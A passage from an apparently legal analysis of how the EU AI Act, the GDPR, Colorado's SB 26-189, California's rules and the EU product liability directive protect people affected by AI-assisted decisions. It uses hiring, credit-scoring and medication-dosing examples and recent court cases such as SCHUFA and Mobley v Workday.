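HB26-1139 has the strictest rule on records. Insurers must ensure that their systems produce and keep documentation, audit logs and records of how they manage the model, to demonstrate compliance. They must also tell the regulator what qualifications their reviewers have and how they keep the information for audits. The logs ought to cover the human review of refusals, since it is in the same section of the law. But the Act doesn't specify what the logs must include about the reviewer, so a log might contain only a name and the word "approved".

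A useful record would show what the reviewer checked, such as the child's weight and the dose per kilogram. A rule that measured only review time would encourage nurses to leave drafts open.

AB 3030 sets no fine and leaves enforcement to the bodies that already regulate health facilities, clinics and doctors. But regulators often depend on complaints, and a parent who receives an unlabelled message has no reason to suspect that AI wrote it. A family whose insurer refuses to pay at least knows that a person or an AI has decided against them.

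## Rules that protect the person a decision is about

Some laws apply whenever an organisation uses AI to help decide something about a person, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or pay them a benefit. They apply regardless of who operates the system or whether the person has ever seen it. The two main examples are the high-risk rules of the EU AI Act, most of which will apply from December 2027, and a Colorado act that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

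Suppose a warehouse company uses software to score 80 job applicants from 0 to 100, and a recruiter interviews the ten with the highest scores. The job requires a forklift licence. One applicant lists hers on the second page of her CV, and the software misses it. She scores 41 and receives a rejection email. Chatbot laws don't protect her, because she never talked to a chatbot. She also has less protection than a patient, because the recruiter works for the company and owes her no professional duty, so condition (d) of the four-part test fails.

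### What the EU AI Act gives the applicant

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and a system can qualify in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that need an independent safety assessment under other EU law, such as many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment (such as software that scores job applicants), credit scoring, access to public benefits, the pricing of life and health insurance, emergency triage, and parts of education and justice.

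Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to assist in making them, must tell those people that it is using the system. The duty therefore still applies when the recruiter takes part in the decision. The article sets no deadline or form for the notice, although under the Act's preamble it should cover the system's purpose and the right to an explanation.

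Article 86 gives that right to anyone about whom a deployer makes a decision based on an Annex III system's output, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The person must also believe that the decision adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If the company explains itself honestly, the applicant will learn that a low score kept her out and perhaps that the software found no licence, but the AI Act does not oblige anyone to reconsider her. For that she would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR.

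Article 27 requires a deployer to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must name the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. This is the only one of the three provisions that makes a deployer consider affected people before it decides about any of them. But it binds only public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance, so it does not cover the warehouse company. Deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority but need not send them to the groups they have named.

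None of these provisions was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which called the warehouse company the "user". Edwards fairly complained that the proposal gave people like the applicant no rights, and Articles 26(11) and 86 partly fix that problem.

The Act also tries to improve the professional's judgement. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which closely matches conditions (b) and (c). Lawmakers have just softened the more general duty in Article 4, which concerns the AI literacy of staff. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers must take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

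Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The article does not list breaches of Article 27 or 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national rules.

### The filter for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) takes some Annex III systems out of the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider can rely on it if the system is intended for one of these purposes:

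- a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating the files.

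A system that profiles people, which broadly means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically, is always high-risk. The scoring software therefore cannot use the filter.

The filter works much like an intermediary exemption, because both assume that a person makes the judgment before or after the software runs. But the filter depends on what the provider intends the tool to do, and nobody has to show that the person had time to judge.

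Suppose the warehouse company had instead bought a simpler tool that copies CVs into a table with a column for licences, and the recruiter deleted every row where that column was empty. The tool would make the same mistake, and the applicant would get the same email. But this tool scores nobody, and its provider could reasonably call its work a narrow procedural task. The applicant would then have no right to a notice or an explanation under the AI Act, even though the empty cell decided her case more completely than a score of 41 would have.

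The filter is still defensible. Without it, an office that used AI to sort incoming post for its personnel department might have to run a full high-risk compliance programme. The provider must also document why its system qualifies and register it in an EU database, so a regulator can at least find the tools that claim the exemption. The 2026 amendments left those duties in place. A rule that also depended on whether the tool's output alone could exclude someone would fit the purpose better.

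### Later dates for the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 86 depends on the same list of uses, so rejected applicants are unlikely to get much from it before December 2027 either. The regulation also made the Article 27 assessment easier. Deployers may reuse parts of the impact assessment they already carry out under data protection law, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, must supply a questionnaire and an automated tool. But a data protection assessment concerns what happens to people's data, so a deployer that copies too much from it may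 overlook other effects on those people.

### Colorado replaces its 2024 act

Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (2024), an intermediate version of that bill, required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, with a presumption that they had done so if they followed specified steps. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* lists other duties that the redraft was meant to drop or weaken: a risk management policy, yearly impact assessments and reports to the attorney general.

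Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The 2024 act would have made companies check for bias before they refused anyone, while the new one, which is mainly a disclosure law, makes them inform each person after a refusal. The warehouse applicant can find out her own score but not whether the software gives lower scores to applicants over fifty, which a yearly assessment might have revealed. The new act confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, but without the assessments, claimants have one less source of evidence.

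The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) calls the person it protects a "consumer", though they need not buy or use anything. The term includes employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone whom a business in the state evaluates for access, eligibility or opportunity there in a *consequential decision*. A consequential decision is one about access to, or the terms of, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. So "consumer" here means what "affected person" means in Europe, and almost the opposite of "user" in the companion chatbot laws.

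### Material influence and the human in between

The act applies if an AI output *materially influences* a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. A score that determines which ten applicants get an interview qualifies.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, set a much higher threshold. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This intermediary exemption is fairly careful, since its requirements resemble conditions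 (a) to (c). It would not cover the warehouse company, because the recruiter never looked at the seventy applicants below the cut. If he had studied every file and still rejected the woman with the licence, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's still might.

Whether Colorado's law would do so depends on rules that the attorney general is writing. The August 2026 draft offered two standards for judging influence, each with a presumption that a company could rebut. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) suggested that companies would find the second easier to satisfy, and a revised draft of 6 October adopted it. Under that standard, an output is presumed to be a material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial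 information, that it consistently applied a hard cut-off, or that other records from the time prove the output was not a material influence.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to the presumption on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw argues that it mistakes correlation for causation and penalises accuracy, because a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as the software for good reasons of their own still triggers it. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but a presumption settles who has to produce the evidence, and only the company knows how the recruiter worked. If the recruiter writes down an opinion before opening the score, the presumption will be easy to rebut. Without it, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter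 was thinking.

The exception for hard cut-offs is more troubling. A company that rejects everyone without a licence applies a consistent rule that humans wrote. If the software wrongly reports that an applicant has no licence, a literal reading of the exception might still deny her the act's protection.

### Notice, explanation and a second look

A deployer must give clear and conspicuous notice before using a covered system. It can do this with a prominent public statement near the point of contact, such as a link on the page where people apply, though most applicants will probably not read it.

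The explanation after an *adverse outcome* is more useful. An adverse outcome is a refusal, a termination, a material reduction, or materially worse terms that limit a person's access. Within thirty days of the decision, and without waiting for a request, the deployer must send:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the system played in it;
- simple instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used;
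- an explanation of the person's rights to correction and human review.

The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also require the letter to give the principal reasons for the outcome. Citing "internal standards" would not be specific enough, but citing credit score and length of employment would be. If a score was a principal reason, the letter would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A deployer that cannot explain how its system influenced the decision would be in breach, which gives buyers a good reason to avoid software whose developer cannot explain this to them.

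Crenshaw argues that disclosing scores would expose proprietary models and help fraudsters, and would prefer that companies disclose only the categories of data behind a score. That would defeat the purpose of disclosure for the applicant, because a letter telling her that the software considered "qualifications" would not reveal that it had missed one. The act also already excludes technology used for fraud prevention, which weakens the fraud argument.

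She can then ask for a correction. The right covers facts such as the licence, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software had marked her as unreliable because of a gap in her employment, she could correct the dates of the gap but not the judgment that she was unreliable.

She can also ask for *meaningful human review*, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and the act sets four further requirements. The reviewer must:

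- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in conducting the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of input and the main factors behind it.

This definition is close to the four-part test. Its information requirement matches condition (a), its training requirement matches the skill in (b), and the reviewer's authority and independence from the output match (c). It does not require that the reviewer have enough time. Developers that sold the system for such decisions must support the review by documenting known limitations and explaining how to conduct it. On condition (d), the reviewer still works for the company. The August draft would help by requiring, where feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the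 person who did. It would also require the company to record the reviewer's identity, the times, the evidence and a written justification.

Crenshaw says that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with power to override, and that the draft rules go too far. This omits half of the statutory definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. In one respect, the August draft requires too little. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was under the threshold, not examine the underlying evidence. That may be sensible for a store card, but it tests only the software and would not reveal an error in the credit score.

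Timing limits the remedy too. The company has 30 days to send its explanation and, under the August draft, 45 days to finish a review. After up to 75 days, someone else will have the forklift job. The draft would suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible", which is realistic for an eviction or a cancelled benefit but seldom for a job.

| For the rejected applicant | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules |
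|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Can human involvement remove the protection? | Not for scoring software | Only if the output did not materially influence the decision | Yes, if the human properly analyses the case |
| Notice of AI use | Yes, with no set time | Yes, by public notice | Yes, when the business collects her data |
| Explanation | On request | Automatic, within 30 days | On request |
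| Human review on request | Not under this Act | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Often not for hiring tools that only assess ability |
| Size of business | Any | Any | Only above certain thresholds |

### Drafting tools, chatbots and clinics

Colorado's act excludes tools used only to summarise, translate, draft or otherwise arrange material for human review as part of administrative work. This exclusion is similar to Europe's filter and has the same weakness. A manager who reads AI summaries of eighty CVs may never learn about an applicant's licence if the summary omits it, even though the software has ranked nobody. A separate exclusion for summaries is better drafted because it no longer applies if the system produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. But omitting a licence is arguably none of these, so the applicant would still have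 a difficult argument.

The act excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody has contracted, advertised, configured or intended it for use in consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits such use. If the recruiter pastes the CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, the policy may forbid this, but the recruiter still intends to use the answer in a decision. The act refers to intention "by a person", not only by the developer. On that reading the exclusion fails and the company owes the applicant the usual explanation, while the developer, which did not sell the chatbot for hiring, owes no documentation. A court could read the phrase more narrowly. Some use policies also fail the second condition. OpenAI's, for example, does not prohibit high-stakes decisions that a human reviews.

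The largest exclusion concerns health care. Most of the act does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to contractors when they work for them. HIPAA covers health insurers and nearly all clinics and hospitals, so although health care is one of the act's listed domains, few of its patients get the act's rights. Three things survive:

- Employment decisions remain covered, so a nurse who applies to a hospital has more rights against its software than a patient there.
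- Patients must receive a general notice that the organisation uses advanced technologies, which it may combine with its other notices.
- A patient whom a covered system assesses for financial assistance must be told what part the system played, what types of information the organisation relied on, and how to ask for a correction or a human review.

The exclusion does not cover providers operating from outside Colorado, which could matter for online clinics. Most of the act also does not apply to FDA-regulated medical devices.

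These exclusions affect the family whose health insurer refuses to pay for a third night in hospital. The family could not use the act's human review to challenge the refusal, because HIPAA covers health insurers, and insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant with the act in their insurance business. The family would have to rely on the insurer's ordinary appeal process.

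### Enforcement and unfinished rules

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's notice, explanation and review duties. If the company sends no explanation, the applicant cannot sue over that failure, though she keeps any claim she has under other law. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company gets notice and sixty days to fix it, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This cure provision expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the work for the fiscal year ending in June 2027, assuming it would need 0.4 of an employee.

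A company that breaks the act in one isolated case therefore runs little risk. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has also said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw still wants the rules to include a grace period of at least twelve months. EPIC, the privacy group, complains that the draft leaves deployers ways to avoid responsibility. Both may be right, since rules that burden small firms with paperwork can still leave loopholes for firms determined to find them.

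The act requires final rules by 1 January 2027, the day its own duties take effect. The attorney general's office held its hearing on 26 October, about two months before the deadline, and can still change the draft rules on points such as the presumption and the disclosure of scores.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 act, and that enforcement was suspended. It is unclear how far the suspension reaches, because the legislature has since repealed that act. The attorney general's office is still preparing to apply the new law from January. A challenge to the 2024 duty to prevent discrimination would not carry over directly to a duty to explain a refusal, though xAI or someone else could bring a new case.

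### Harm without a decision

These laws do much more for the warehouse applicant than for the 12 kg child. If an AI tool drafts a dose of 1,800 mg and the nurse sends it, the clinic is probably outside Colorado's act because of HIPAA. Without that exclusion, the act's definition of a consequential decision might just cover a dose, since it includes actions relating to the provision of health care. But the parent would still get no explanation or review, because those rights depend on an adverse outcome and nobody refused the child anything.

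In Europe, a drafting tool that counts as a medical device in class IIa or above would be high-risk from August 2028 under the present rules. Its provider would have to manage risks and design for human oversight. But Articles 26(11), 27 and 86 apply only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so the parent would get neither notice nor an explanation. If the overdosed child then arrived at an emergency department where software ranked patients by urgency, the family would have a right to both, because Annex III lists emergency triage.

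This gap does little damage where device law or a nurse's professional duties apply. An explanation thirty days after an overdose would be of little use to the child, who needs someone to check the dose beforehand. The gap matters more where nothing else applies. Suppose a volunteer at a charity asks a chatbot whether a client qualifies for a housing benefit, and it wrongly answers that she doesn't. The volunteer passes this on, and the client never applies. If the benefits office had refused her, she would have been entitled to reasons, but it has made no decision. The volunteer holds no licence and was only trying to help. The client has lost the same money as a rejected applicant, but on an ordinary reading neither law gives her anything.

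## When one company scores and another decides

The warehouse company bought the software that gave the forklift driver a score of 41. If she complains, the supplier can say that the employer rejected her, and the employer can say that it doesn't know how the score was produced. Credit agencies and banks divide scoring and deciding in the same way, and courts on both sides of the Atlantic have had to decide whether the company behind a score is accountable to the person it scored.

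### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

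This goes further than the AI Act's right to an explanation, but the word "solely" could create a very wide exemption for intermediaries. If a bank clerk's signature on a refusal were enough to make it a human decision, all these rights would disappear.

### The score as a decision

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers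 made the decisions.

The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The Court said that it was, if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 has three conditions, and the Court applied each of them to the score instead of the bank's refusal:

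1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did, because it was profiling by statistical methods.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The score is itself the decision, so a clerk who acts on it afterwards cannot make it less automated. What clerks do matters only under the third condition, and only if they depart from the score often enough to weaken its effect.

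The Court's main reason was that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how the score was calculated. The Court saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them. On the four-part test, such a bank fails condition (a), because it lacks the information, and condition (c), because it hardly makes the decision itself.

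The judgment does not ban credit scoring, but scoring that meets the test needs one of the three exceptions. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law supplied one. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, now has a duty to comply.

The Court also refused to treat the score as a mere "preparatory act", whereas the AI Act's filter exempts some preparatory tools from its high-risk rules. The Court's reasoning could help the applicant whose licence was left out of the table of CV data, because Article 22 covers automated processing in general, not only scoring. But the Court has ruled only on a credit score, and a court might not extend the reasoning to a missing fact.

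Hiring software also differs from SCHUFA, where the agency was a *controller*, the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to use personal data. A supplier that only runs software on an employer's instructions usually is not one, so the employer would be making the automated decision. The GDPR would still protect the applicant, because its preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, and a recruiter who never opened her file hardly intervened.

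### What the person can find out

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a later judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, deals with the explanation owed to the person scored. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment the operator had acted on.

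An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The company had told CK nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When she challenged that refusal, a court-appointed expert said she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

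The Court of Justice put more weight on whether the person scored could understand the explanation. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and contest the result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, and the duty applies even when the system is complex. A national court may accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the outcome.

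That kind of explanation would suit the warehouse applicant well. If she read in a letter that a forklift licence would have raised her score from 41 to 85, she would see at once that the software had missed the licence she already has.

Companies cannot refuse to explain a score simply by claiming trade secrecy. They must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This answers much of the complaint that explanations expose proprietary models. But the remedy is slow. The judgment came more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and her case then had to return to Vienna.

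### Plans to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would weaken the article, which is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. Neither change would redefine "decision", so SCHUFA's scores would probably still count as decisions, but more of them would be lawful.

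The member states seem reluctant to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their early compromise text appeared to drop the proposed changes. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes that position's effects on sensitive data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses over 1,000 amendments that MEPs have tabled to the privacy rules. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

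### Suing the supplier in America

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so rejected applicants have turned to discrimination law. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in a federal court in California, but did not sue the employers that had turned him down. He alleged that Workday's screening tools had a *disparate impact* based on race, age and disability, meaning that they disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it.

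Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court rejected his lawyers' theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. The court accepted their other theory, that Workday could be the employers' agent, because the employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. This matters because the federal discrimination statutes include agents in their definition of "employer", as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains.

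That ruling, in July 2024, decided only that the allegations were good enough to proceed. The main steps since then are:

- **May 2025.** The court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective action on age discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at this stage is low. Mobley met it by alleging a unified policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".
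- **January 2026.** Workday argued that the federal age discrimination act gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all. HR Dive reports that two federal appeal courts have taken that view, while the California district court had held the opposite in 2017. The age claim was still in the case in November.
- **June 2026.** Judge Rita Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she also let through a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment as proxies for disability.
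- **November 2026.** Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone, and Workday says it looks only at job qualifications. Workday's main defence sounds much like SCHUFA's. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the November filings, in which Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge".

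The agent theory would not help every rejected applicant. Software that overlooks the forklift driver's licence on the second page of her CV treats her badly, but that alone isn't discrimination. She would need to show, for example, that older applicants have longer CVs and so the software misses more of their qualifications. *SCHUFA* protects people of any age from an unexplained automated refusal, but it doesn't address whether the refusal was fair.

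### Proving that the output settled the matter

The two courts apply different laws but ask much the same question, which is whether the output in practice decides what the organisation in the middle does. The European test is whether the score plays a "determining role", and the American test is whether employers handed over the job of rejecting applicants. Both are harder to meet than Colorado's "materially influences" standard, which a score can meet as one factor among several.

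The finding in *SCHUFA* concerned only refusals. A low score almost always meant no loan, and it didn't matter whether a high score guaranteed one. Similarly, the warehouse software rejected seventy applicants, even though it did not choose which of the ten interviewees got the job.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates by score | Whether people just below a cut-off do much worse than people just above it | The bank or employer |
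| Overrides | How often staff depart from the output, and why | The bank or employer |
| Access logs | Whether anyone opened the file before rejecting the person | The employer, or a supplier that hosts the system |
| Settings | Whether the customer switched scoring on, and whether low scorers drop out of view | The customer and often the supplier |

A sharp drop in refusals at a cut-off score is strong evidence that a bank relied on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants who score 49 and 15 per cent of those who score 51. The two groups are almost equally creditworthy, so the cut-off must explain the difference. A refusal rate that falls smoothly as scores rise is much weaker evidence, because a careful loan officer who never saw the score would also refuse weaker applicants more often. Experiments on how readily professionals accept AI output can make reliance plausible,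 but they cannot show whether a particular bank relied on a score.

One of Workday's arguments has a similar problem. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly had rejections, whatever software the employer used. A useful test would compare the rejection rates of similar applicants with the feature on and off.

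Workday's argument about proof is stronger. The company says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Applicants can hardly supply that evidence, because an employer's rejection email does not normally mention a score. If the court leaves the burden of proof entirely on them, most may lose even if it accepts the agent theory.

### Two objections to looking past the middle

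Suppliers object that they cannot see how each customer uses their product. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and each configures the features, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. A credit agency has the same difficulty. It may send the same score to one bank that refuses applicants automatically and another that reads the whole file, and under *SCHUFA* the score is a decision only in the first case.

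This is a good argument against treating millions of applicants as one class, but a weaker one against holding the supplier responsible at all. Workday's own brief sorts employers by whether they had enabled a disputed feature, so a supplier can find out that much. It can also ask customers how they use scores, forbid automatic rejection in its contracts, and design the screen so that low scorers stay visible. It cannot know whether a particular recruiter considered a particular file, but liability should not depend on that alone.

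The other objection is that it is unclear where strong reliance begins. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the outcome in *SCHUFA* rested on a factual finding by the referring court. Reliance in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but the judgment does not settle whether a bank that follows a low score seven times in ten relies on it strongly. An agency could move in or out of Article 22 as its customers' habits change, without changing its own product.

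A fixed percentage of overrides would be easier to apply but also easy to game. A bank could tell its clerks to approve one low scorer in ten, more or less at random, and then present the overrides as proof of human judgement. Requiring a written reason for each override would make this harder, since a clerk who had not read the file would have little to write.

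## Who can claim compensation when a professional used the tool

Unlike the rejected forklift driver, who wanted an explanation and a second look at her file, a child with liver damage needs money for treatment and perhaps for later care. In both Europe and the United States, the family can sue the nurse or the clinic for careless treatment. Whether they can also sue the developer of the drafting tool depends a good deal on how the law treats the nurse's part in the error. Under a new EU directive, the developer remains fully liable even if the nurse was also careless. A bill in the US Senate would instead protect the developer because a nurse used the tool.

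### Software as a product in the EU

*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product does, even if the manufacturer took every care. The EU has had such rules since 1985, but lawyers disagreed over whether they covered software, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian firms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the point by including software in its definition of a product, and its preamble makes clear that this includes software supplied through the cloud.

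The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left out products released on the 9th, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this. A drafting tool released in the summer of 2026 stays under the old rules until an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

Any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim. The child does not need to have bought the tool, used it or known about it. This makes it one of the few rules on AI that protect affected persons and let them enforce that protection. The parent can sue on the child's behalf. An insurer that has paid the hospital can also sue if the law or a contract transfers the child's claim to it.

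Suppose a small software firm in Lyon sells the drafting tool, which runs on a language model from an American company. The firm is the manufacturer. The American company can also be liable if its model is a defective component. Because that company is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can then be liable too. The family can demand the whole sum from any liable party. The American company is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished tool or from the firm's instructions.

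The clinic is normally outside the Directive. *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a case note from the London barristers' chambers 2TG, describes an earlier case in which a faulty heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The Court of Justice held that the hospital was only providing a service, so the 1985 rules did not apply to it. Similarly, in Januschewsky's view, a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to prepare letters to clients does not become its manufacturer, though she is liable for mistakes in the letters under ordinary rules.

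The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a clinic that builds its own tool counts as one. A clinic can also become liable as a manufacturer by substantially modifying a tool it has bought. Hospitals in the trials of AI-drafted replies often adjusted the model themselves. Giving it a friendlier tone would not be a substantial modification, but setting up a writing aid to calculate doses might be, because it could give the tool a new purpose and create a new hazard. If the developer had consented to such changes, they would count as within its control, and the developer would remain liable.

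### Proving that the tool was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for.

In the paracetamol case, the developer would point to its instructions that nurses check every dose. The family would reply that a company selling a tool to save nurses' time can foresee that some drafts will go out unread. If the instructions settled the matter, the developer could avoid liability just by telling the nurse to be careful. A court could prevent this by asking whether the developer had good reason to expect a real check, which is much the same as applying the four-part test. It should also ask how easily the developer could have prevented the error, which in this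 case would have taken one multiplication.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is hard for a parent who has never seen the software, so the Directive provides some help:

- **Disclosure.** Once claimants have shown that their case is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A court may require the defendant to present it in an understandable form.
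- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant does not disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- **Presumed cause.** If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Complex cases.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

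The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

A draft with a 1,800 mg dose of paracetamol for a 12 kg child looks like an obvious malfunction. The family might also rely on a breach of safety rules if the tool calculated doses without ever undergoing the assessment that medical device law requires. They could not yet rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

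The disclosure rule binds only the claimant and the defendant, which leaves a gap when a professional used the tool. The developer may hold the draft and the model's settings, while the clinic may hold the record of what the nurse saw and how long she looked at it. If the family sues only the developer under the Directive, they will need other national rules to get the clinic's records.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would probably not help with misplaced decimal points, since developers know that language models make mistakes with figures. Software companies cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from an update they controlled or from their failure to provide a necessary safety update.

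### When the nurse was careless too

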